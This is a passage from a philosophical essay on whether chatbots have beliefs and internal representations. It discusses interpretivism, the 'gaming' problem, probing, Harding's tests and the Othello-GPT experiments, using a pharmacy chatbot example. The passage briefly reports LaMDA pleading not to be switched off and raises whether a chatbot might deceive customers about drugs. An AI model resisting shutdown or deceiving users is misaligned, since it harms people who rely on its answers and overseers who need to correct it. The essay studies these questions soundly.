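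Donald Davidson also built rationality into the idea of a believer, but he required more of it. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973) he imagined an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language. The meaning of the speaker's words depends partly on his beliefs, and his words are most of our evidence for those beliefs, so the interpreter has to work out both together. If Kurt says "Es regnet" whenever rain is falling near him, the interpreter will naturally guess that the words mean that it is raining, but the guess works only if Kurt is usually right about the weather. Davidson concluded that an interpreter must assume that a speaker's beliefs are largely true and consistent. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. He also thought that a false belief can be about rain only if the believer has a background of true beliefs about rain.

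So nobody can have just one belief, a view philosophers call holism. Believing that the tablets contain no penicillin requires many other beliefs about medicines, swallowing, allergies and so on, though there is no fixed list. A machine that could print only the sentence "The tablets contain no penicillin" would not have that belief. The pharmacy's chatbot comes much closer to meeting this requirement, since it can produce thousands of connected truths about antibiotics, and the principle of charity favours reading its contradiction as a mistake by a system that is mostly right about them.

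In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson argued that a creature can't have beliefs unless it understands that beliefs can be mistaken, and that this understanding requires language. On this view, dogs and infants have no beliefs, which few cognitive scientists accept. Davidson was also wary of judging a machine by typed conversation. In a 1990 essay on Turing's test, he argued that an interpreter needs to see which things in the world prompt the machine's words. By that standard, we would learn more by watching the chatbot respond to changes in the stock database than by reading its transcripts.

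### Looking inside

Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state with the right content and effects, and that behaviour is only a sign of it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe the corresponding method. Researchers list the features that make a state a belief, find a candidate state in the network, and check whether it has those features. The features are in dispute, but the approach has the advantage that it can explain why Block's machine would have no beliefs however well it conversed.

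We can ascribe beliefs to other people without examining their brains because we know they are built much as we are, and can reasonably infer that what produces a behaviour in us produces it in them. We can't make that inference about a chatbot, so we have reason to look for evidence inside it, and we can examine a network far more closely than a living brain. Goldstein and Levinstein, who find the behavioural evidence about language models suggestive but "not decisive", count this access in favour of the representationalist approach.

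How much a system's internals matter may depend on which mental state we are ascribing. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, from "shallow" ones such as belief and desire, which depend on it less. If he is right, finding that a network works very differently from a brain is not by itself a reason to deny that it has beliefs. Internal evidence would still be relevant, because even a shallow concept can exclude a lookup table.

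### Whether belief can be the default

All these standards put the burden of proof on whoever ascribes a mental state. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, move it to whoever denies one. They borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. If we had written to a pen-friend for a lifetime, we would not doubt that the friend had a mind, and it would be arbitrary to change our view just because the friend turned out to be a machine. They argue that when something converses coherently and knowledgeably, we should treat it as having a mind until somebody produces a defeater, a fact that cancels the support our evidence seemed to give.

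One possible defeater is that a system's success doesn't carry over to new cases. A tutor whose student does well on her arithmetic tests will reconsider whether he can do arithmetic if he scores no better than chance on everyone else's. Grzankowski and colleagues accept the principle but warn that failures often have other causes. Language models have struggled to count the r's in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the problem may lie in how they take in the word rather than in how they reason. People also overlook things they know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. The chatbot's contradiction could be a similar lapse.

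Another possible defeater is an account of where the behaviour came from, such as "it only predicts the next token". Such an account displaces a belief only if it competes with the belief as an explanation and is the better of the two. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that it usually meets either condition. A description of someone's neurons doesn't compete with the explanation that she took an umbrella because she expected rain. "It predicts tokens" would have explained the chatbot's writing "amoxicillin", "ibuprofen" or anything else, so it doesn't help us predict which it will write.

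They allow one important exception. Developers train models on a huge number of human descriptions of experience, which plausibly explains in full why a model describes experiences. This explanation does compete with the suggestion that the model has experiences. They therefore limit the default to undemanding states such as belief, desire and knowledge. They use Jerry Fodor's version of representationalism as an example of an undemanding account. They call a belief in his sense an "F-belief", and say that even if human belief involves more, an F-belief is a real but less demanding mental state.

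This is a sensible reply to blanket dismissals, but it gives the customer less support than it first appears to. Her conversation with the chatbot is supposed to justify the default, but an F-belief is an internal state, and the conversation shows her only its supposed effects. The default also lapses when there is special reason to think appearances mislead. Training on human text seems to be such a reason in the case of experience, and the argument depends mainly on whether it is also one in the case of belief.

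In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers suggests a way to postpone the dispute. He says that chatbots have quasi-beliefs. A system quasi-believes a claim if interpreting it as believing the claim makes sense of its behaviour and helps to predict more of it in a wide range of cases. An interpretivist would call that belief, but Chalmers leaves open whether it is. An engineer at the pharmacy could report that the chatbot quasi-believes the tablets are ibuprofen, use this to predict its next mistakes, and trace the fault to a database entry, all without taking a side in the philosophy of mind.

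DeVita finds explanations of this sort hollow and worries that they could lead us to overlook states in AI systems that have no human counterpart. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user. The example is weak because ELIZA made almost no use of what it was told, so anyone who treated it as curious would soon make bad predictions. But Congdon has a point when he says that we will eventually have to find out whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. By the standard for believers, a false belief is defective as a belief. The definition of quasi-belief requires only that the interpretation fit, so it doesn't settle whether the chatbot itself has gone wrong when the tablets turn out to be amoxicillin.

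### The gaming problem

In a 2023 essay for *Aeon*, the philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews gave the strongest reason to distrust conversational evidence of sentience, the capacity to have feelings. They called the problem gaming. YFile (2023), York University's news site, carried their definition, in which a system without feelings uses human-generated training data to mimic behaviour that is likely to persuade people that it has them. Their example was LaMDA, a Google model that had pleaded not to be switched off. Such a plea from a person would be good evidence of fear, but LaMDA's training data already contained people's fears and their discussions of what would convince them that a machine was sentient. Gaming doesn't require any intention to deceive. In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch contrasted AI with animals,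 since a mouse that behaves as if it were in pain hasn't learned what people find persuasive.

The same problem arises for belief, and it weakens even signs that are more specific than fluency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pharmacist says "I'm certain, I've checked the box" in 80 per cent of cases where she believes the tablets are safe and in 4 per cent of cases where she doesn't. The ratio is 20 to 1, so by Bayes' theorem her words would raise the probability that she has the belief from 50 per cent to about 95. Now suppose a chatbot has learned that confident reassurance usually comes next in such conversations, and produces it 80 per cent of the time when it has the belief and 70 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The ratio is 8 to 7, so the same words would raise the probability only to about 53 per cent.

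A system could conceivably show every outward sign of pain and feel nothing. Interpretivists think belief differs from sentience in this respect. For them, having a belief consists in fitting a pattern of signs, so anything that showed every sign of a belief, in every situation, would have that belief. Gaming is still a problem for interpretivists because a test samples only a few of the signs. When a person passes, we assume that the rest of the pattern is there, because in people it normally is. But a model may have learned only the signs that people tend to write about, which are also the ones they tend to put in tests.

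This suggests that some behaviour is harder to game. A model can easily write "I believe". But suppose a chatbot, without being prompted, removes the tablets from an allergic customer's order, suggests a suitable substitute, and changes both decisions when the database changes. It could have learned this from examples too. But to do it reliably with unfamiliar customers and new products, it would have to keep track of what is in the tablets and act on that information, which is a good deal of what we meant by belief.

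### Bonard's method

Bonard proposes a procedure that could, in principle, settle such questions without anyone's having to understand a network's inner workings. He designed it to find out whether an AI system can genuinely communicate, but it applies to other mental capacities too. It has three steps:

1. Take the best available theory and spell out which mental capacities are required.
2. Find or devise experiments that test for those capacities.
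3. Give the experiments to the AI system, with whatever changes it needs.

If the system does as well as people, and in a similar way, its results count as evidence that it has the capacities. One of Bonard's examples is the false-belief task. Sally puts her sweets in a box and leaves, someone moves them to a basket, and the subject has to say where Sally will look. Young children tend to say the basket, because they don't account for Sally's false belief.

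Bonard's method improves on casual conversation because the experimenter has to decide in advance what would count as evidence. He also sees that a system might pass for the wrong reasons. An image classifier may recognise cows by the grass behind them. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, matched human scores on a standard test of language understanding but did badly on a reworded version because it had been relying on keywords. Bonard therefore recommends test items that differ systematically from the training data. He would not credit a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut explains its success. *Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) adds that experimenters should paraphrase each item and sample several answers, since a single answer is a poor guide to what a model can do.

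These precautions work well against shortcuts, which tend to fail when the test changes, but less well against gaming. People have published so many variations on the false-belief task that a model could handle a new one by imitating how people answer. The evaluation rule makes this worse, because we should expect human-like results from a system trained on human text whether or not it has the capacity. Even human-like errors are only weak evidence of the capacity, since Grzankowski and colleagues cite evidence that models reproduce human biases. The strawberry example also shows that a result unlike a person's doesn't rule the capacity out.

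The method needs experiments in which a believer and an imitator would give different results. Bonard partly provides for this. He also counts the activity of brains and artificial networks as "behaviour", and he wants tests of the processes between input and output that are fine-grained enough to expose a lookup table. He cites a 2023 study that found structural similarities between brain scans of people reading words and language models' representations of the same words. With such tests, his method can address the gaming problem, but it loses much of its original advantage, which was that nobody would need to examine a system's internal workings.

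### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Researchers cannot entirely avoid the problem of gamed behaviour by reading beliefs directly from a network's internal activity. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a piece of information in that activity. A probe trained on the activity that true and false sentences produce might sort new sentences correctly. But Friedman and Duede point out that the same result could arise if the network were tracking something that usually goes along with truth, such as what experts widely believe. A pattern of activity doesn't show by itself what it is for, so we have to find out by seeing what the system does with it.

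They illustrate the point with weakly electric fish, which sense objects in the dark through distortions in an electric field. Researchers had applied broad electrical signals to the whole fish and mapped the response in detail. They did not realise until they watched the fish hunt that prey produce narrow signals, while broad ones come mainly from other fish. When they then tested narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

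Friedman and Duede's main example is the distinction, taken from the philosopher Michael Bratman, between believing something and merely accepting it. A nurse may treat a new patient as allergic to penicillin until the records arrive, though she thinks it unlikely that he is. She accepts that he is allergic and acts on that, but she doesn't believe it. A state of acceptance in a network could guide its output, cohere with other states and appear across many subjects, just as a belief would, and Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can distinguish the two. We can distinguish them by changing the situation, because acceptance varies with what is practically at stake, while belief is supposed to vary with the evidence. We could vary the danger of a mistake while keeping the evidence fixed, then do the reverse, and see which change affects the state.

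To interpret an internal state, researchers can change it and check whether the model's recommendations, calculations and use of tools change as we would expect if the state were a belief with the proposed content. This may seem circular, since we turned to internal evidence because behaviour was unreliable. But the behaviour that gaming undermines most is a model's statements about itself and its performance on familiar tests. A model is much less likely to pass a test of this kind just because its training data described it.

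### The cost of getting it wrong

Shevlin warns that users who wrongly attribute mental states to chatbots may trust them too much, become attached to them and neglect other people. Such attributions are common. In a survey he cites of more than 3,000 people in some seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed a chatbot to be conscious. Companies encourage this by designing chatbots to seem human. But correcting the mistake may not remove these harms. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* argues that a user can become drawn to a constant companion, and be harmed by it, without ever concluding that it is conscious.

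Refusing every ascription also has drawbacks. Van Dijk and colleagues worried in 2023 that playing down what language models learn would discourage people from studying how they work. Refusal also creates a safety problem. If a chatbot tells an allergic customer that amoxicillin is safe, the pharmacy will want to know whether the chatbot was mistaken or deceptive. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, the answer depends on what the model believes. Someone who rules out beliefs from the start therefore can't ask which it was.

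The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must demand more evidence when more is at stake. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, for example, should require much more confidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. This division of labour suits ascriptions of mental states well. A customer's allergy affects how probable it must be that the chatbot has a belief before anyone relies on that ascription, but it doesn't make the ascription any less probable.

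Suppose we gain B by acting on an ascription if it is true, and lose C if it is false. If p is the probability that it is true, acting is worthwhile when p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose the pharmacy is deciding whether to let the chatbot answer allergy questions unsupervised because it has stable beliefs about which medicines are penicillins. If success saves a little staff time, a gain of 1, and failure brings a loss of 999, the probability of success must be above 99.9 per cent. Suppose also that an engineer suspects the chatbot believes the tablets are amoxicillin and is telling customers otherwise. If investigating brings a loss of 1 when the suspicion is false and a net gain of 99 when it is true, she should investigate at any probability above 1 per cent. The high stakes raise the probability needed to justify trusting the chatbot, but lower the probability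 needed to justify investigating it.

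## What makes an internal state represent something

An engineer at the pharmacy might find a pattern of activity in the chatbot's network that appears when a conversation turns to amoxicillin or another penicillin, but not when it turns to ibuprofen. This correlation isn't enough to make the pattern stand for "penicillin-type", as the example of tree rings showed. Rings correlate with a tree's age, but they can't be mistaken about it. If a hundred-year-old tree added no ring in a year of drought, and a forester counts its 99 rings and concludes that it is 99 years old, the forester has made the mistake.

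*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes representation from information by whether it can be false. The paper uses "information" to mean whatever we can learn from a thing's causal history, so information is always true. A representation can be false because it is about what it is meant to represent. A rock warms and cools with the air, so it carries information about the temperature just as a thermometer does. But only the thermometer is meant to show the temperature, so only the thermometer can show it wrongly.

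Fred Dretske gave information a strict definition, which Goldstein and Levinstein set out. Given certain background conditions, a state s carries the information that p if and only if

P(p | s) = 1

By this definition, a state that carries the information that some tablets are a penicillin never occurs when they aren't. Other philosophers require only that the state raise the probability of p. Such a state can occur when p is false, but that doesn't make it wrong, because a state can be in error only if there is something it is supposed to do. Dark clouds, for example, make rain more likely, but nobody thinks they are in error if the day stays dry.

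### Functions and mistakes

Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea all explain "supposed to" in terms of functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. A heart that stops still has that function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a state can have the function of tracking flies and still occur when there is no fly. In Millière and Buckner's example, a frog has a neural state that is usually caused by flies and occasionally by bees. If the state meant whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee". But if frogs have this state because it helped their ancestors catch flies, then on a functional theory it can mean "fly", and the frog makes a mistake when a bee causes it.

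Dretske, Millikan and Shea define a state's function differently. For Dretske, a learned state represents what it carried information about by the end of the learning period, and it is in error if it later occurs without that thing. For Millikan, content depends on what the parts of the animal that use the state need in order to do their job. The frog's tongue and stomach do theirs only if there is something to eat, so the content is closer to "food there". Shea starts from a task that a system performs reliably because evolution or learning has favoured it. A state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition helps explain how the system performs the task. His account is the easiest to apply to a network, because training keeps whatever helps the network perform.

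A common objection is that history rarely determines a single function. Flies, food and small dark moving things occurred together in the frog's past. The engineer has the same problem with her pattern, which might track penicillins or only words that end in "-cillin". The difference matters when a customer asks about Augmentin, a brand that contains amoxicillin. If the pattern doesn't appear, it has either failed to track penicillins or worked correctly as a detector of word endings. To choose between these descriptions, we would need to know which correlation made the pattern useful in training.

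Functional theories also have the odd consequence that if someone filled a file with random numbers and by chance reproduced the chatbot's weights exactly, the copy would represent nothing. It would write the same sentences, but nothing would have selected its states for anything. Some philosophers think this refutes the theories. Defenders accept it in exchange for an explanation of error, and it makes no practical difference to trained networks.

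### Harding's three tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, derives tests for networks from ideas that many of these theories share. She divides a network into earlier layers, which turn a text into a pattern of activity, and later layers, which turn that pattern into an output. For the pattern to represent a property, it should carry information about the property, the network should use that information to do its task, and the pattern should be able to misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

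To test for information, the engineer would train a probe. She would run many passages about medicines through the network, label each by whether the medicine is a penicillin, and see whether the probe could learn to sort new ones. Harding measures the result with Shannon's mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before we look at the pattern h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the passages are about penicillins, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe always assigns 95 per cent probability to its answer, and is right 95 per cent of the time, then H(Z | h) is at most about 0.29 bits. The pattern therefore carries at least about 0.71 bits of information about the property, and a better probe might find more.

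To test for use, the engineer would erase this information from the pattern and watch the output. If the chatbot stopped warning allergic customers, that would suggest it had been using the information. But the same pattern may also carry the information that the medicine is an antibiotic, and if the erasure damages that too, the lost warnings are weak evidence. Harding therefore requires probes for other properties to give nearly the same readings before and after the erasure. The later layers might also extract the information differently from the engineer's probe, so the erasure has to work against every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers. Harding admits that how to decide which probes qualify is an open problem.

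The test for misrepresentation starts with a false statement. Suppose the chatbot wrote that the tablets contained no penicillin-type antibiotic, although the name "amoxicillin" was already in the conversation. The engineer's probe reads the pattern as "not penicillin-type". She shifts the pattern towards "penicillin-type", changes nothing else, and lets the network continue. If it now warns the customer, she has evidence that a misrepresentation caused the original sentence. If the sentence doesn't change, the error had another cause. Harding distinguishes both results from a case in which the network's activity carries no information about penicillins, since then there is no representation to be wrong.

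The tests depend on a standard of correctness that they don't provide. The engineer chose to label the passages by drug class, so she will count the pattern as wrong about Augmentin even if its function is only to detect "-cillin". Millière and Buckner argue more generally that reading and altering a pattern isn't enough to distinguish a representation from a mere link in a causal chain. Making that distinction also requires a theory of what the pattern is for.

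*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions much like Harding's for information and use but drops misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. A chatbot could represent the tablets correctly and still omit the warning because its instructions told it to be brief. That is a fair reason not to require a separate test for misrepresentation. But a state that could never be wrong would only carry information, as a tree ring does, so the account still has to explain what makes error possible. *Use and usability* (2026) describes two possible sources of error, the task, as in Shea's theory, and the format in which the rest of the system can use information. If the later layers can read only simple weighted sums of the activity, even the best such sum will sometimes misclassify a drug, and we could call those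 cases misrepresentations.

### A network that learned Othello

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment on whether a network trained to predict sequences can come to represent what the sequences are about. The experiment is old and the network was tiny by current standards, but few later experiments are as easy to follow from beginning to end.

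Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so telling which discs are black from a list of moves requires working through the effects of each move.

Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as "F5 D6 C3", and the network's only task was to predict the next one. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memory can't explain this, because another copy, trained on games that never began with one particular opening move, had an error rate of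 only 0.02 per cent, even though the restriction removed a quarter of all possible games.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activity. At the best layer the probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe, trained on a network with random weights, was wrong about 26 per cent of the time.

Goldstein and Levinstein explain that this result isn't enough to show that Othello-GPT represents the board. A powerful probe might recover the list of moves from the network's activity, learn the rules of Othello in its own training, and compute the board itself. The probe would then represent the board even if Othello-GPT didn't. The poor results on the random network are evidence against this, since that network's activity also preserves some information about the moves, but they don't rule it out.

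The intervention gives better evidence. Li and colleagues took a game in progress and chose a disc, say a white one on E6. They adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe classified that square as black. They had to repeat the change at later layers, because those layers also draw on earlier activity that still reflects the original board. Then they compared the network's predicted moves with the moves that would be legal if the disc were black. If there were nine such moves, they took the network's top nine predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the altered boards.

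In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training data could have led to such a board, so the network can't simply have linked familiar lists of moves to their continuations. It seems to have used the encoded board to work out which moves were legal.

The intervention also produced something close to misrepresentation. The altered state was wrong about the game in progress, and the network predicted the moves one would expect from that particular error. Harding's test instead starts with a mistake the network makes unaided and looks for a correction that removes it. A version of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues trained on human championship games would suit that test better, because 5.17 per cent of its top predictions were illegal.

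### Later work on Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe because linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the network's activity, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that those linear probes did badly because they looked for black and white, whereas the network encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. With those labels, a linear probe was right up to 99.6 per cent of the time. Adding a single vector to the activity at each layer could then flip a disc in the network's encoding of the board. This worked about as well as the original method, with an average of 0.10 errors. These results make Goldstein and Levinstein's alternative much less likely, since a weighted sum is too simple to simulate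 a game of Othello.

Li and colleagues used the categories that came naturally to them, but the network had organised the same facts differently. The engineer's probe for "penicillin-type" could likewise be an imprecise measure of some other category that the engineer's network uses, such as "drugs that people report reacting to".

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often settled on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the complete board could be read. The encoded board doesn't explain this. Near the end of a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. But altering the encoded board late in the game still changed the moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network apparently uses both the board and some shortcuts.

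Millière and Buckner report research from 2024 which suggests that Othello-GPT works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but usually give the right answer together. There is also no evidence that it plans by playing out future moves. These findings count against saying that it has a single consistent model of Othello, but they don't show that its state for the square E6 fails to represent E6. People also judge distance by combining cues that can conflict, and they still represent distance.

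In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All of them learned the layout of the board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy on a measure that needed no labelled examples, and they learned very similar features. So the original result wasn't specific to one small network. Millière and Buckner describe 2025 evidence from a network trained on simple computer programs instead of board games. It learned to follow chains of assignments, such as "x is y" and "y is 5", using internal states that worked whatever the variables and values were, which researchers confirmed by intervening on those states.

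All these tasks are much tidier than the pharmacy's, where a conversation doesn't determine what is in a box of tablets. In Othello, the list of moves completely determines the position, so a network that reads every move has all the facts about the board. Millière and Buckner say it is more controversial whether ordinary language models exploit a correspondence between their internal states and the real world's structure.

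### The job of a text predictor

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin used the functional theory to argue that a pure text predictor such as GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, represents only text. He suggested that we can infer what a system's states are likely to represent from what the whole system is supposed to do and what information it needs to do it. GPT-3's function is to continue a text in a likely way, which requires information about which words tend to follow which, but not about skin or rashes.

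GPT-3 could answer many trivia questions, such as "Who was King of England immediately before John?" Butlin argued that it might represent only that sentences such as "John succeeded Richard I" are common, and nothing about the kings. He answered the objection that people use GPT-3 to find out about the world by arguing that a use gives a state its content only if that use helped to shape the system. Using a dictionary as a doorstop, for example, doesn't give it the function of holding doors.

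Butlin's claim is about the standard for judging GPT-3's states, so he could allow GPT-3 any number of abilities. He therefore avoids the redescription fallacy of saying that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. But his argument moves quickly from the function of the whole system to the functions of its parts. Othello-GPT was trained to predict moves and acquired states that track discs. A text predictor could have acquired states that track drugs in the same way.

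The best support for Butlin's view comes from cases where the training text is wrong. If most of it wrongly said that a drug contained no penicillin, a good text predictor would repeat the error, and its output would be correct by the standard of its training. The frog's mistake is different, because the frog gets no meal from a bee. When the text is wrong, then, pretraining favours states that track what people write about a drug over states that track what the drug is.

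Butlin thought that a chatbot could be different if it had a job in the world, such as questioning patients and recommending treatment. This medical chatbot succeeds if its diagnoses are right, and it is most likely to succeed by building up an accurate picture of the patient's symptoms. By the same reasoning, the pharmacy's chatbot could represent the tablets, because its job is to tell customers what is in them.

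However, it matters how the pharmacy made the chatbot. If it only added standing instructions to an existing model, the whole product has the function of informing customers, but the network's weights haven't changed. Harding notes that it is unclear whether what a model picks up from its input, without any change to its weights, should count as the kind of learning that gives states a function. So the strongest case that the chatbot represents tablets depends on its training after pretraining.

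### Feedback, tools and the grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised an older version of the worry about text. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese dictionary, where each string of characters leads to more characters and never to a horse or a tree. His symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols inside a computer could mean something in their own right, without a person to interpret them.

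In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that replacing symbols with lists of numbers doesn't remove the grounding problem. A language model's vector for "penicillin" lies near its vectors for related drugs because the words occur in similar contexts, which is still a relation among words. They distinguish five kinds of link that people call grounding, which Cojocariu (2026) also sets out in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*. A state might be linked to sensory or motor states, to other words, to an understanding between speakers, to a stock of knowledge, or to the thing itself. Only the last, called referential grounding, answers Harnad's question.

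In the view of Coelho Mollo and Millière, some language models have such a link between their internal states and the world. The first part of the link is a chain of causes, as when patients react to penicillin, doctors write about the reactions, and training on that text changes the model's weights. The second part is selection. Developers reward answers that are accurate as well as pleasant, so training favours internal states that contribute to accurate answers, and those states thereby acquire the function of carrying information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that this doesn't show that a model understands anything.

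Butlin's argument about GPT-3 may not extend to current chatbots, because they are trained by feedback, a use that shapes the system and so counts under his own rule about functions. But raters reward what they believe is accurate. If they share a popular mistake about a drug, their feedback will reinforce it, just as pretraining did, and the model might then have learned to track approval. What the model tracks probably varies by topic. The facts help determine which internal states survive training when raters check answers against a drug reference or a program tests the model's code by running it, but not when raters go by what sounds right.

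Tools help with the causal part of the link. In a later blog post on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that more language models are now part of systems that use tools, and that more of them handle images as well as text. If the pharmacy's chatbot checks the stock database before it answers, a change in stock can change its internal state within seconds, even if nobody has written about it. But up-to-date information is not enough for representation, since a thermometer wired to a random display receives it too. The chatbot's states have the function of tracking stock only if something, such as training that rewards correct use of a database, has favoured them for getting the stock right.

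Training a model on images does not guarantee referential grounding either. Developers can train a model to predict which captions belong with which pictures, and the model can do that well by learning how people tend to caption pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither pictures nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding.

Harnad accepts that some words can be grounded through others. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn from a description what a zebra is. But he would object that a system can't acquire all its words this way, because it would then have only words defined by other words, as in a dictionary. Cojocariu agrees that only referential grounding matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models might succeed just as well without any link to the things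 themselves. If so, the link doesn't explain their success. To get evidence on this, the engineer could look for drugs that the training text mostly describes wrongly but whose true composition appears in the material that raters used, and check whether the network's states track the wrong descriptions or the true composition.

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, thinks this discussion rests on a mistake. He traces the grounding problem to the theory that the mind is a computer that manipulates symbols in a private language of thought. Nobody uses those symbols in public, so it is unclear what connects them to the world. He thinks English words do not raise this problem, because a community's norms for correct use give a sentence like "This is a dog" its meaning. Those norms leave patterns in text, and a language model can learn the norms from those patterns. On his view,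 the model needs nothing further to connect the words to dogs.

To support this, he extends Bender and Koller's story of the octopus that couldn't help with the bear. Suppose it had also listened to two islanders who were experts at fighting off bears and talked about nothing else. It could then have given excellent advice without ever meeting a bear or a stick. So the octopus lacked only the right conversations, and anyone who still thinks something is missing is relying on a disputed theory of meaning.

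Gubelmann's reply works well for the chatbot's sentences, and it agrees with the accounts on which words get their meaning from a community, but it works less well for what goes on inside the network. He argues that language models contain no symbols in need of grounding, and that anyone who disagrees must show what the symbols would help to explain. But a state can be about something without being a symbol in a language of thought. The frog's neural state isn't such a symbol, and we can still ask what it is about and when it is wrong. Treating one of Othello-GPT's states as a record of the disc on E6 also helps with explanation, because it lets us predict what happens when someone changes that state.

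He also says he would have to reconsider if research gave decisive reasons to think language models have something like a language of thought. In 2024 he found no solid evidence that they combine elements systematically enough. The network that learned to follow variable assignments regardless of which variables were used is some evidence of that kind, though it learned from artificial programs rather than ordinary text.

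## Whether a model believes what it says

Suppose the engineer's tests give her good evidence that a pattern in the chatbot's network represented the tablets as free of penicillin when the chatbot wrote its first sentence. She still can't tell the customer that the chatbot believed this, because a network can represent a claim without treating it as true. For example, it can represent a claim that a customer has only asked about.

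A system may believe what it writes without writing it because of that belief. Suppose a pharmacy instructs its chatbot to reassure every customer. The chatbot writes that a packet of ibuprofen contains no penicillin, and it correctly believes this. But it would have written the same about amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The customer therefore can't rely on the sentence, even though it is true and the chatbot believes it. She needs a chatbot that would have written something else if it had believed the tablets contained penicillin.

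### Four conditions for a belief

The usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work well on a language model. Economists, for example, can pay people for good forecasts. Under one payment rule, the Brier score, someone who announces a probability x for a claim receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. A pharmacist who is 80 per cent sure of a claim can expect 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84 dollars if she announces 0.8, but only 0.80 if she claims to be certain, so she expects to earn more by being honest. A chatbot can't collect the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

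Researchers can read every number in a network, change any of them and rerun the network from the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside for a mechanism by which a model tags sentences as true or false, perhaps with some degree of confidence, and uses the tags to work out what to write. They set four conditions for calling such a tag belief-like, each of which a tag can meet to varying degrees.

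The tags should be accurate about matters we would expect the model to get right. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, and inaccurate tags couldn't do that. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the tags be reasonable, since developers could fill the training text with falsehoods and leave a reasonable model with false beliefs. They chose accuracy because it is much easier to test. The engineer would start with settled facts, such as that amoxicillin is a penicillin. Tags that did no better than chance would fail. But tags could also do well by tracking something that usually goes along with truth, which is the problem Friedman and Duede raised. A tag for "easy to verify online" would score well on pharmacology but be useless on the contents of one particular box.

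The second condition is coherence. If "The tablets contain penicillin" has a tag of 0.9, then "The tablets do not contain penicillin" should have one near 0.1, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change its tag. The tags should also cover combinations, such as "The tablets contain penicillin and the syrup contains ibuprofen". Without some coherence, we couldn't say what the model believed. If the engineer found 0.9 for "contain penicillin" and 0.8 for "are free of penicillin", she couldn't tell the customer which one the model believed. People aren't perfectly coherent either, so Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for enough coherence to make talk of belief useful. The engineer can test for coherence without knowing what is in the box.

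The tags should also be uniform, meaning that one way of reading them works for every subject. Suppose high values along some direction in the network's activity marked truths about ingredients, while low values along it marked truths about patients' allergies. Someone who learned to read the tags from ingredients would read every claim about allergies backwards. Uniformity matters because we most want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where we can't check the answers, and we can do that only if a method that works on known facts also works on those subjects.

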